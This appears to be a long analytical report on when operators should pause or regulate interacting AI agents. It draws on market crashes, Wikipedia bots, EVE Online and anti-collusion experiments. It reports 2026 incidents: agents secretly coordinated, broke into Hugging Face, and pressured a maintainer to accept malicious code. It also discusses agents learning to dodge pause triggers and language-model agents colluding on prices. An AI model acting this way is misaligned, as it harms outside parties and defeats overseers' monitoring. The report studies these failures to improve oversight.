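CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report Regarding the Events of May 6* (2010) says the pause brought buyers back by giving traders time to enter, change and cancel orders. CME Group owns the exchange and was judging its own safeguard, and nobody can know how the price would have moved without the pause. But the explanation is plausible, and Kirilenko and colleagues, who studied that day's trading records, also recommend short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening.

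The episode supports intervening quickly more than it supports intervening on weak evidence. The software intervened at the bottom of the crash, when the buy orders had almost run out and the danger was obvious. Kirilenko and colleagues propose that exchanges pause trading when they detect a significant imbalance between buying and selling. Such pauses could come sooner but would presumably stop more harmless trading too.

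### Outsiders bear much of the harm

An operator that counts only its own losses will wait too long if most of the damage falls on other people. Knight itself lost the most, but its orders also moved the prices that everyone else paid. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading. The SEC notes that some traders got worse prices and others got better ones, so part of the effect was a transfer between outsiders.

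Two incidents in July 2026 fit the premise more closely. In one, the OpenAI agents that had secretly set up a message board broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents also compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, but that the incident did not affect its products or customer data. Hugging Face had no part in the tests and no say in how OpenAI ran them.

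The other incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and pressured the project's maintainer to accept it. One agent also left public offers of collaboration, which later agents used. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on somebody being vigilant.

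Both incidents support acting on weak evidence, but they don't support the premise about speed very well. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know what the team's finding implied. They fixed the faults they knew of and restarted the tests, and within days the agents were communicating again. OpenAI did not detect the wider intrusion until 19 July. At AISI, the activity ran from 25 to 28 July before a general security alert revealed it. In both cases people had days or weeks to act, but they lacked monitoring of the right activity or, at OpenAI, a rule for reporting early signs to somebody with the authority to stop the tests.

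OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but the company tested the monitor on an incident it had already studied closely.

### Copies of one model fail together

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) argues that agents built on the same model behave alike because only their context and the software around them differ. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents that came online together gave their branches of a shared software project the same name. That was harmless, but the same tendency can lead many agents to make the same bad decision.

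In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they soon flooded the system with small programs that requested a place 30 times per second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. None of the agents needed to be malicious for this to happen. They faced a social dilemma, because asking more often helps an agent if the others hold back, and they all responded in the same selfish way.

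Shared failures can overload a system more often, even if the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose 100 agents use a queue, each has a 1% chance of flooding it on a given day, and the queue can handle five floods at once. If the agents fail independently, more than five will flood it on about one day in 2,000. If they always fail together, all 100 will flood it on one day in 100, so the queue collapses about twenty times as often.

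The operator also learns more from a single failure when the agents are close copies. If one agent causes a flood, the other 99 are probably about to do the same, which is a reason to pause all of them. With independent agents, one flood would be no evidence about the rest. But a harmless quirk will also show up in every copy, so a false alarm can lead the operator to pause 100 agents unnecessarily, which disrupts far more work than pausing one.

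Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, distinguishes two ways misbehaviour could spread through a group of agents. They may pick it up from each other, as when OpenAI's agents justified continuing the attack by pointing out that their peers were doing it. Or something in their shared environment, such as a website or a codebase, may trigger it in all of them. Pausing the agents early could stop them from influencing each other, but it would do less about a shared trigger, which they would encounter again once the operator restarted them. Anderson also recommends that the monitor be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family, because a copy might share their flaw.

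Anthropic expects more variety among agents outside the laboratory, where they have different backgrounds and run on different companies' models. The incidents of July 2026 suggest that agents tend to fail together, but with many exceptions. Only about 700 of OpenAI's 1,200 communicating agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI reports that some agents objected or declined to take part. At AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. An operator should therefore treat one agent's failure as a warning about its copies, but not as proof that they will fail too.

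A pause may also be the wrong remedy for this kind of failure. The agents in the job-queue experiment would probably have flooded the system again if the operator had paused and restarted them. A limit on requests per agent would address the cause. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on protocols, though it warns that success depends on the agents' instructions and on how willing the model is to collaborate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, still lists circuit breakers and limits on how fast agents can act among the work the foundation would like to fund. Advocates of automated containment are recommending tools whose effect on groups of AI agents is still largely a research question.

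### A short pause is cheap

The five-second trading pause in 2010 did traders very little harm, and AISI's response probably did little harm too. AISI stopped all runs of the test within an hour of the alert, although most of the 122 had gone as intended. Stopping a test mainly causes delay, so AISI did not need to know first which runs had gone wrong.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule that, for its most severe alerts, the people on call must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the usual burden of proof. The right deadline depends on how fast harm accumulates. Half an hour would have been fast enough for an intrusion that developed over days, but at Knight's rate of loss it would have cost about $300 million. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

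A pause becomes disruptive when it has to last. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the two regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if a major news event moved the market. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models, and at the end of August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The company describes the cost and the delays to its research as significant. This pause may well have been justified, but an operator can't evaluate it as if it were no more disruptive than a five-second halt.

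The pause in 2010 also applied to everyone trading the E-Mini. In SIPRI's main example, which is hypothetical, one state's agent attacks computer networks and another state's agent defends them. The attacker learns that more aggressive attacks succeed more often, the defender learns that striking back works better than passive defence, and their conflict escalates towards real damage. No single operator could pause both agents, and a state that paused only its own defender might leave its network exposed. Pausing therefore carries little risk for a marketplace that can stop both sides of a dispute, but it could be harmful for an operator that controls only one.

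Pausing one market does not protect the markets connected to it. After the E-Mini began to recover, many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades, many of them for ordinary investors, went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. If an operator pauses agents in one place, the damage may similarly continue elsewhere. Automatic halts can also have side effects, and a pause does not by itself undo existing collusion.

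### Knight's first repair made things worse

While the bad orders were going out, Knight's staff tried to find and fix the fault on a live system. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated the old code on those servers, so they too began sending unwanted orders, as the eighth had.

The repair had a negative e because it increased the harm it was supposed to prevent. When e is zero or negative, p·e·H cannot exceed (1 − p)·C, so no level of suspicion justifies intervening. A large H makes a harmful intervention worse, because the harm it adds grows with H. The precautionary argument depends on the unstated assumption that intervening is more likely to help than to hurt, and an operator acting on weak evidence often does not understand the problem well enough to be sure of that.

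Advocates of early intervention can reply that Knight should have disconnected the servers first and looked for the fault afterwards. They seem right, because disconnecting requires only the belief that something is seriously wrong, while a repair requires a correct diagnosis, which people lack at an early stage. In Partnership on AI's definition, real-time detection leads to a halt or a call to a person, and doesn't include automatic repair. The case for intervening early is therefore mainly a case for stopping agents, and much less for correcting them.

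Even stopping an agent can do damage. Halting one halfway through moving a company's records, for example, may leave the records unusable. The very early interventions that spoiled runs in Vasudev and colleagues' experiments were more like repairs than halts, but they are still a reason to be cautious about acting at the first sign of trouble. An operator can reduce the risk by working out beforehand where its agents can stop safely and by rehearsing the stop.

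### Rare disasters and ordinary disputes

Most disputes among agents are nothing like Knight Capital. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 disputes a year, one of which leads to a disaster costing $5 million. A pause prevents the disaster half the time and costs $1,000 whenever the dispute was harmless. Pausing every dispute would cost about $10 million a year and prevent $2.5 million of harm on average. Pausing a dispute is worthwhile only if its chance of causing the disaster is above about one in 2,500. That threshold is very low, but the chance for any given dispute is only one in 10,000.

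If the operator added a crude alarm that flagged 90% of the disasters and 10% of the harmless disputes, it would pause about 1,000 disputes a year, at a cost of $1 million, and prevent $2.25 million of harm on average. This would be worthwhile even though about 999 of the 1,000 pauses would be unnecessary. In this example, the precautionary argument can justify acting on very weak evidence, but the operator still needs some evidence that separates the dangerous disputes from the rest. It also has to pay for the alarm. Partnership on AI concedes that monitoring can add costs comparable to those of deploying the agents, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm the people who respond to it.

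The result depends heavily on the size of the imagined disaster. If the disaster would cost $50 million instead of $5 million, pausing all 10,000 disputes becomes worthwhile even without an alarm. Since nobody has good data on the worst outcomes, an operator that wants to intervene can nearly always think of a harm large enough to justify it.

Famous cases make this harder because people remember them for their size. SIPRI puts the cost of the flash crash at about $1 trillion, but most prices had returned to normal by 3:08 p.m., so the lasting losses were far smaller and fell mostly on those who had traded in the meantime. Kirilenko and colleagues think such crashes probably do little to impair the market's ability to allocate resources and risks. There is also no comparable record of the mornings when a broker saw something odd, did nothing, and lost nothing, so Knight's 97 e-mails look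 like a clearer warning than they may have been at the time.

How soon an operator should intervene depends in practice on what the agents are able to do. Partnership on AI asks how serious a failure would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how much freedom the agent has to choose tools and remember past sessions. It rates scheduling as low-stakes and treats financial transfers and deleted data as irreversible. An operator can answer these questions before any dispute begins. Two agents that keep moving each other's meetings can safely be left until somebody has time to look. If they could also delete each other's files, the operator would have good reason to pause them at the first sign of conflict.

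## The case for standing back

An operator that stands back lets its agents compete, quarrel and bargain, and steps in only when one of them breaks a rule the operator announced beforehand. The arguments for this approach come mostly from writing about other subjects: Wikipedia's editing programs, markets and online games.

Advocates of early intervention stress H, the harm still to come. The case for standing back rests on the other terms in the threshold, C / (e·H + C), and on p, the probability the operator compares with that threshold. Much of what looks like harm is useful, so p is lower than it seems. The operator knows too little to design a good settlement, so e is low. C is high because intervening can wrong people who broke no rule. Intervening may also change how everyone behaves afterwards, which a calculation about a single dispute leaves out.

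### Rivalry as a service

As the earlier example of two sellers showed, a price war that hurts both sellers can benefit their buyers. An operator that ended the price war by getting both to charge 15 would create collusion, which operators should prevent.

Principals often want their agents to clash. A buyer wants an agent that plays suppliers off against each other, and a firm that has one agent write code and another look for faults in it wants the second to challenge the first. A lack of conflict is no easier to interpret, because it may be a sign of collusion, and economists disagree about how readily pricing algorithms collude.

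### Wikipedia's bots

The best evidence that observers mistake useful work for conflict comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers write small programs, or bots, to fix links, undo vandalism and tidy categories. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) measured conflict by counting reverts across all edits to 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. A revert undoes somebody else's work by restoring an earlier version of a page. On English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots 105 times each on average, compared with 3 times for humans. In pairs that exchanged more than five reverts, bots took turns more evenly than people did. Their reverts were typically about a month apart, and some exchanges lasted for years. The paper concluded that bots interact as inefficiently as humans, and suggested that this was because bot owners had no formal way to coordinate.

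"Even Good Bots Fight", a study of Wikipedia, reports that bots make far more edits than people and that a smaller share of bots' edits are reverts. It also found that most of the disagreement involved bots that maintain links between language editions.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, looked at what the reverts were for. They collected 561,936 reverts between bots in the articles of seven language editions up to 2016. Half came at least 62 days after the edit they undid, and the other bot never reverted back in 94% of cases. They then followed individual cases through page histories, discussions and developers' requests for permission to run their bots. From these cases they built more than 60 text patterns to match bots' edit summaries, sorted all the reverts by task, and checked random samples by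 hand.

About 96% of the reverts came from maintaining links between articles in different languages and repairing redirects, the pages that forward readers from an old title to the current one. In February 2009, for example, an editor added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on Japan–United States relations, and Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the redirect again, which restored the text that Xqbot had replaced. This counts as one bot reverting another, although both bots ran the same code for the same purpose and the only disagreement was between the human editors, about punctuation.

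Geiger and Halfaker estimate that about 0.5% of the reverts were real conflicts between bots, and at most 4%. If Wikipedia had paused bots whenever one reverted another, about 199 of every 200 pauses would have interrupted useful work. The pauses would have been worthwhile only if stopping one real conflict did more good than 199 interruptions did harm, or 24 at the higher estimate. An operator that started by switching off the bots that reverted others most would have switched off Xqbot, which kept links working.

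A cap on reverts would have been just as damaging. In March 2013, after the period Tsvetkova and colleagues studied, a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia in 20 days. It was deleting links that a new central database had made redundant, and Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group had approved the job beforehand.

More careful filters help, but most of the reverts they catch may still not be conflicts. Geiger and Halfaker also looked for pairs of bots that had reverted each other more than once on the same page, counting only reverts made within 180 days. About 30,600 reverts met this test, but only a tenth of them were possible conflicts. To tell which reverts were conflicts, the researchers had to know the purpose of each edit, which a bot's own summary can misstate. In July 2016 a fault made CyberBot II delete references it was supposed to repair, while still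 labeling these edits as rescuing sources. AnomieBOT kept restoring the references, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times before users complained and CyberBot II's developer switched it off and fixed it.

The Wikipedia case supports leaving agents to get on with approved work more than it supports leaving them alone altogether. Each bot there has a specific task that the approvals group has accepted and a developer who must answer complaints. Any administrator can block a faulty bot, and anyone can restore an old version of a page. Geiger and Halfaker found no real fight that Wikipedia's editors had not already resolved, but one harmless quarrel about link formatting ran for more than two years before anyone noticed. A marketplace where nobody can find the agents' owners or reverse their payments would have much less reason to be relaxed. (Halfaker worked for the foundation that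 runs Wikipedia, though the researchers published their data and code for others to check.)

### What the operator does not know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner can gather the knowledge of particular circumstances that is scattered among individuals. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately, without regulation. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a 2025 essay by Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, applies both ideas to AI agents. Krier argues that people rarely strike such deals because finding one another, agreeing terms and enforcing them is too expensive, and that agents could make all of this far cheaper. In one example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma sets a fee for diesel lorries on their street, and a delivery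 firm's agent works out whether to pay or take another route, whereas a ban would treat essential and frivolous trips alike.

The same reasoning applies to an operator whose two agents both want tonight's slot on a shared computer. Suppose the agent that doesn't get it must wait until tomorrow. Running tonight is worth $600 to A's principal and $50 to B's, but the operator sees only two requests marked urgent. If it gives the slot to B, A can offer B $200 to swap, which leaves A's principal $400 better off than waiting and B's principal $150 better off than keeping the slot. If it gives the slot to A, A keeps it, because B would pay at most $50. A runs tonight either way, so the operator doesn't need to know whose job is more urgent. Its choice affects only who ends up with the money. If it paused both agents to end the conflict, it would prevent the deal.

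### Weak enforcement and absent parties

The swap creates $550 of value, so it will not happen if arranging it costs more than that. Someone also has to enforce it, because once B has given up the slot, A gains by not paying. Krier suggests automated escrow, which holds the payment until both sides have done their part, along with reputation systems and, ultimately, the courts. Truces that coding agents reach among themselves usually have no comparable enforcement.

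It is also unclear how much agents will reduce the cost of bargaining. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to make searching and contracting cheaper, but also to cause congestion and make prices less transparent. They leave open the overall effect on welfare. When an agent bargains, it may also reflect the objectives of developers, platforms and advertisers alongside those of its principal. Stocker and Lehr (2025) call these other parties "shadow principals" in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*.

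Bargaining starts from whatever rights the parties already have, and this matters most when one side is poor. Krier concedes that a poor farmer might accept too little money from a rich factory for the right to pollute because the farmer needs cash now. He leaves the starting rights to law and democratic politics. The operator of a private platform largely sets those rights itself, so it has influenced the outcome before it decides to stand back.

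The most serious objection is that the parties to a bargain ignore everyone else. The obvious deal for the two sellers is to charge 15 each, and agents that are better at bargaining will reach it more easily, at the buyers' expense. Krier's answer is to give outsiders agents too. The agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form a coalition and name a joint price for accepting a factory's pollution. Likewise, a hundred buyers would be in a much stronger position if their agents jointly refused to pay more than 12. Until outsiders have such agents, though, the argument supports standing back only in disputes that harm only the parties themselves.

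Krier also accepts that some harms, such as an engineered pandemic, have no acceptable price, and wants the state to prohibit them. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) go further. They would like agents to negotiate copyright licences, but they expect miscoordination, conflict and collusion among those agents, and propose supervision that can correct such failures before they cause wider harm.

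### Taking sides

An operator that restrains one agent to benefit another takes something from a principal who may have done nothing wrong. Suppose a marketplace cancels a sale because the seller's agent out-negotiated a weaker one. The seller paid for a capable agent and followed the marketplace's terms. If those terms did not forbid hard bargaining, the seller had no way to avoid the penalty.

Wikipedia faced a similar choice over Mathbot, which maintained lists of mathematical topics that a group of editors used to coordinate their work. Other bots kept changing its links to fit the site's general guidelines. Pausing either side would have decided the dispute in favour of one group of editors. Instead, the editors argued for two months, writing 17,500 words, and agreed to keep two sets of lists, one that followed the guidelines and one for the mathematics group. An operator reading the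 logs would probably not have thought of this compromise.

CCP Games, the company behind the online space game EVE Online, explains in *Reimbursement Policy updated* that it wants to apply the same standards to everyone in a similar situation, and that it often finds the best way to do this is not to interfere at all.

This argument does not apply when one operator owns all the agents, because there is no other principal it could treat unfairly. It is weaker when the sides are very unequal, because doing nothing then lets the stronger agent win under rules the operator chose.

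### Deceit and war in EVE Online

In EVE Online, players build fleets, trade and fight wars over territory. CCP Games' *A Reminder Regarding Scamming & Charity Events* confirms that the game permits scams, confidence tricks and theft. In a statement quoted by Engadget, the company also defends piracy, espionage and extortion. PC Gamer's *Risk = ISK* describes a common trick in which a seller advertises a month of game time for 1.5 million units of the game's currency but writes the contract for 1.5 billion.

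The operator still steps in to protect the game itself. Under CCP Games' *Team Security* (2022), players who automate their play get a three-day ban for the first offence and a permanent one for the second. Players also may not exploit programming errors or forge the company's data. CCP Games' *Notice concerning scams citing the wallet API* bans a scam that used fake transaction records, because many victims thought the software was broken and contacted customer support.

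Other prohibitions keep harm from spreading outside the game. Players may not trade the game's currency for real money, use charities as a front for scams, or harass each other in real life. The company also protects beginners. When experienced players preyed on them, staff member GM Homonoia (2012) extended the protected area to another star system and threatened to add more. One player objected, saying the company should define exactly who was off limits.

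Most of these rules let staff intervene without deciding who was right in a quarrel. Staff can check whether someone forged a record or automated their play, but harassment is harder to judge. In the forum discussion of CCP Games' *Policy Update*, a post apparently from staff says that the team considers context, intent and history, and issues far more warnings than bans.

EVE's players join a game in which others may rob them, and many enjoy the danger. Somebody who sends an agent to buy a washing machine has not agreed to a similar risk. An operator of AI agents should therefore copy EVE's method of setting limits more than the limits themselves. A marketplace might tolerate bluffing between the agents of two experienced businesses but ban forged receipts, attacks on the platform and tricks aimed at consumers' agents.

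### Rescue and recklessness

EVE's operator rarely rescues players from their mistakes. Under the policy quoted in SVG's *The Shady Side Of EVE Online*, the operator repays scam losses only if the scammer used a verified bug to hide the scam. It also refuses to help players who lend their accounts to friends and lose everything.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. Suppose a principal can spend $50 checking an agent's instructions, which cuts the chance of a $1,000 loss from 10% to 2%. The check saves $80 on average, so it is worth making. If the operator refunds half of every loss, the check saves the principal only $40, and a principal who thinks only of their own money will skip it. The average total cost then rises from $70 ($50 for the check and $20 in losses) to $100.

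An operator can add such effects to K, the cost of intervening whether or not the suspicion is correct. In the earlier example, fixing two sellers' prices for a month was worthwhile if the chance of collusion exceeded 20%, and the chance after the alarm was 27%. If each intervention also led to carelessness in later disputes that cost $15,000, the threshold would rise to 30%, and fixing prices would no longer be worthwhile.

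Refusing to help victims teaches them to be careful only if they could have avoided the loss. A shopper who cannot tell that a seller's agent runs on a better model learns little from losing money. Refusal may also encourage scammers, because scams that reliably make money will attract more people to try them. An operator can avoid this by punishing scammers without compensating victims. The games company Blizzard acts against any scam it can verify but doesn't restore what players lose in trades that its games do not support. Amazon's *What's a Scam?* instead justifies refusing refunds on the grounds that the company cannot always verify that a scam took place. Experienced operators chose these policies, but their choice is poor evidence that refunds would make players careless, especially since refusing claims also saves staff time.

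### What agents learn from interruptions

Agents may also change their behaviour in response to interventions. The clearest analysis concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes how interrupting one agent can teach another to discourage interruptions. In its example, two self-driving cars on a narrow road earn reward for arriving quickly and lose a little for driving too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, often takes control to brake, which slows both cars down. But he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely because this keeps Adam from slowing it down. When it snows and Adam needs to brake, he cannot do so safely.

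Orseau and Armstrong had earlier defined a single agent as safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it learns a policy that would be optimal if they stopped. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that giving each agent an algorithm that meets this definition does not make the group safely interruptible, because each agent's results depend on what the others do. Under their own definition, agents must still try every action in every situation infinitely often, and what an agent learns from a given step must not depend on how likely interruptions are.

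The paper proves that ordinary learners can fail this test, using a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice and earn a point if they match. Suppose B prefers 0 but picks at random a fifth of the time, so it plays 0 in 90% of rounds. A does best by playing 0 too. If the operator overrides B in half of all rounds, making it play 1, B plays 0 in only 45% of rounds. A therefore learns to prefer 1, which is the wrong choice if the overrides stop.

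Under the conditions in the paper, the problem does not arise if each agent can see everything the others do. Otherwise, the system can tell every agent when any of them has been interrupted, and each can discard that step before learning. But the choice of which steps to discard should not depend on how they turned out. If the system deleted every step that ended in a crash, the agents would learn as if crashes could not happen.

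These theorems concern simple agents that can observe the whole situation and keep a table of how much each action is worth. Most agents in use today run on language models that are not retrained after every exchange, although the agents may keep notes and developers may later train new models on records of those exchanges. The likely equivalent in a marketplace is an agent that learns to avoid whatever triggers a pause while continuing the underlying behaviour. If the operator pauses sellers that match each other's prices within an hour, they may learn to wait two hours.

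Operators therefore have a reason to interrupt carefully, but not necessarily less often. A pause for investigation should teach the agents nothing, so the operator should keep it out of the records they learn from. Penalties are different, because an operator that fines two agents for colluding wants them to learn from the fine.

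## The case for setting rules in advance instead of judging each dispute

An operator that intervenes early has to judge every suspicion, and one that stands back still has to decide whether a rule was broken. A third approach is to act mainly before disputes begin, by arranging information, rewards and penalties so that agents have little reason to collude or fight. The main tool is the standing rule, which the operator announces in advance and applies automatically, without judging each dispute.

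Regulators already set rules in advance in human markets. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how the European Commission dealt with container shipping companies that signalled price rises to one another through public announcements. The Commission made them stop publishing price intentions they were not bound to keep, instead of fining them. Similarly, antitrust specialists often recommend sealed bids in auctions because a cartel member can then undercut the others before they notice.

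A standing rule can take effect as fast as AI agents act. Principals also know the penalty for a breach beforehand, and the operator doesn't have to estimate the probability of harm for each pair of agents. The drawback is that a badly designed rule causes the same error in every similar case until somebody changes it. Few authors defend this approach as a whole, so the case for it rests on separate work about marketplaces, language models, financial incentives and stock exchanges.

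### Steering buyers towards sellers who cut prices

Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, asked whether a marketplace can undo collusion by choosing which products its buyers see. The simplest rule they considered was to show buyers only the few cheapest products.

If the sellers compete, this rule drives prices down to cost, because a seller that buyers can't see sells nothing. Buyers lose some variety, but in the paper's model they still gain overall as long as the platform hides no more than about 63% of the products. If the sellers fully collude, the rule always hurts buyers. The sellers can all charge the same high price and let the platform choose at random which to display. Prices fall a little, but not enough to make up for the lost variety.

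The simple rule also doesn't reliably break up the collusion. In the model with two sellers, full collusion can survive if each seller values profit in the next round more than half as much as the same profit now. Algorithms that change prices many times a day easily meet this condition, because the next round is minutes away.

Johnson and colleagues therefore propose a rule that rewards a price cut for longer:

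1. In the first round, the platform shows buyers only the cheapest seller.
2. That seller keeps its place in later rounds unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin.
3. If either happens, the place goes to whichever seller is cheapest at that point.

This rule works by making retaliation expensive. Suppose the platform in the two-seller example adopts the rule with a margin of 4. If A drops its price from 15 to 14, its earnings rise from 250 a day to 400. Without the rule, B could punish A the next day by matching the new price. Under the rule, B has to undercut A by more than 4, so it would have to charge less than its cost of 10. A can therefore expect to keep earning 400 a day, and colluding for 250 is no longer attractive. B can work this out too, so both sellers cut their prices to win the place, and the price falls to 12, where undercutting stops being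 profitable.

Johnson and colleagues tested both rules on pairs of simple learning programs, each with a cost of 1 per unit. When the two products differed a good deal, the programs charged 1.68 without steering. The competitive price would have been 1.47 and the fully collusive price 1.93. The table shows the results when the platform steered all buyers under the simple rule and the most effective share of buyers (96% or 99%) under the lasting one. Buyers' gain, which economists call consumer surplus, is what the products are worth to buyers minus what they pay.

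| Products | Rule | Change in price | Change in buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less alike | Show the cheapest | −7% | −7% |
| Less alike | Lasting advantage | −18% | +25% |
| More alike | Show the cheapest | −8% | +35% |
| More alike | Lasting advantage | −15% | +75% |

The lasting advantage can still hurt buyers. The settings tested differed in how quickly the programs learned and how long they experimented, with 70% of buyers steered. When the products were less alike, the lasting advantage helped buyers in 68% of these settings, compared with 13% for the simple rule. With three sellers, the lasting advantage helped buyers in 98% of settings and the simple rule in none.

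With the margin used in the main tests, most of the benefit disappeared when the platform steered every buyer. A hidden seller then sold nothing over a wide range of prices, so it could not learn that a lower price would help. Programs that could see which seller held the advantage learned better, and the largest gain for buyers rose from 25% to about 50%. This gives operators a reason to explain their rules clearly to the people who build the agents.

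The paper acknowledges that a rule based only on price also gives sellers a reason to cut quality. The 2023 version by Johnson and colleagues adds that the more effective rules may have to treat sellers unequally. Two sellers with the same price and product can get very different numbers of customers because one cut its price first. The article's supplement describes a variant that reopens the place to everyone at random times. In theory, this variant can still bring prices down to cost, provided the margin is large and the platform rarely reopens the place.

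The operator may also lose money by helping buyers. A platform that charges a fixed fee per sale gains when lower prices lead to more sales. One that takes a commission on revenue can lose, and the supplement shows that it will if sellers' costs are close to zero, because prices then fall almost to nothing. In the 2020 simulations, steering reduced revenue per shopper, so a platform on commission would profit from it only if better deals attracted more shoppers. To offset that loss under the lasting advantage, each 1% increase in buyers' gain would have to bring in about 0.3% more shoppers when the products were alike, and 2% more when they were not.

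### A ban in the prompt and a ban with penalties

Steering changes what sellers can earn without forbidding anything. An operator could also tell its agents not to collude, which is much easier when they run on language models. *Institutional AI* compares such an instruction with a rule that the system enforces.

In the experiment, two firms each decide how much to produce of two products, and the price of a product falls as total output rises. Each firm can make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. The firms can't talk to each other, but they see past prices and quantities and keep notes between rounds. They collude by dividing the market, each concentrating on a different product. Competing firms would also specialise somewhat because their costs differ, so the researchers measured how far specialisation exceeded the level expected under competition.

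They tested six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three with the same model on both sides and three mixed. Each pairing played 15 times under each of three conditions, which makes 90 runs per condition:

- No rules: the agents are told only to maximise long-run profit.
- A ban in the prompt: a fixed text prohibits collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warns that somebody may be monitoring.
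- Enforced rules: a program checks each round for signs of collusion and applies penalties from a published list.

The enforcement program, which doesn't use a language model, checks for firms that change output together, firms whose output stays suspiciously similar, products dominated by one firm, and firms that specialise too much. When any of these measures passes its limit, the firm gets a warning. If the pattern continues, the firm pays a fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and persistent offenders face suspension for several rounds. Two rounds of improvement earn a credit that reduces the fine. Each firm's prompt reports its own status and its rival's.

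| Result | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | $79,800 | $76,700 | $66,800 |

The enforced rules reduced collusion in all six pairings. The ban in the prompt lowered the average score from 3.2 to 2.4 when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast, but raised it from 2.9 to 3.6 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini.

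The paper explains the gap with a simple condition. If q is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, S the size of the penalty and G the extra profit from colluding, a purely selfish agent will comply when

q·S ≥ G

Each of the two sellers earns an extra 150 a day by colluding at a price of 15 instead of competing at 12. If the operator catches a quarter of the days on which they collude, the penalty for each seller has to be at least 600 per day caught to cancel that gain. A ban in the prompt carries no penalty, so it can influence only agents that care about something besides profit.

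This is good evidence that an operator should not rely on instructions alone, but it probably overstates what the penalties achieved. The enforced rules came with regular feedback and advice, including an instruction to diversify across products, while the text of the ban never changed. The researchers did not separate the effect of the penalties from that of the extra information. The program also penalised firms on the same measures of concentration and specialisation that the researchers used to score collusion. An agent that learned to keep those two measures low would count as a success even if buyers still paid too much, and the main results don't include what buyers paid. Profits fell, but partly because of the fines themselves.

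Enforcement was still common under the rules. The program imposed at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs, and it issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. The rules saved the operator the work of judging each case.

### Deposits that pay for informers

Penalties are useless if nobody detects the collusion. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose getting the evidence from the colluding agents, much as competition authorities do when they offer immunity to the first cartel member to confess.

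Every agent pays a deposit when it joins the system and gets it back if it leaves in good standing. An agent that has agreed to collude can report its partners anonymously if it puts down a second deposit. The operator then watches whether the accused agents behave as the informer predicted. If they do, the informer receives their deposits. If they don't, the informer loses its second deposit. Only the first valid report earns a reward, and a report made after the damage is done earns nothing.

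The deposit therefore has to be large enough that informing pays better than colluding. Suppose two sellers would each earn an extra 150 a day for 30 days by colluding, or 4,500 each. An informer collects the other seller's deposit, so each deposit has to exceed 4,500. If five sellers colluded for the same gain each, an informer would collect four deposits, so each would only have to exceed 1,125, which makes larger groups easier to break up in this respect.

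Liu and colleagues tested the scheme in a simulation in which ten agents chose tasks worth 100 each and could collude to take the best ones or block others. With no deposit, all the agents colluded. With the models' randomness set to zero, agents running on Gemini stopped colluding once the deposit reached 1,000, and those running on DeepSeek stopped at 2,000, the pay for 20 tasks. With more randomness, some models stopped colluding only at 3,000 to 4,000. At a deposit of 1,000, anonymous reporting lowered DeepSeek's collusion rate from 85% to 63%.

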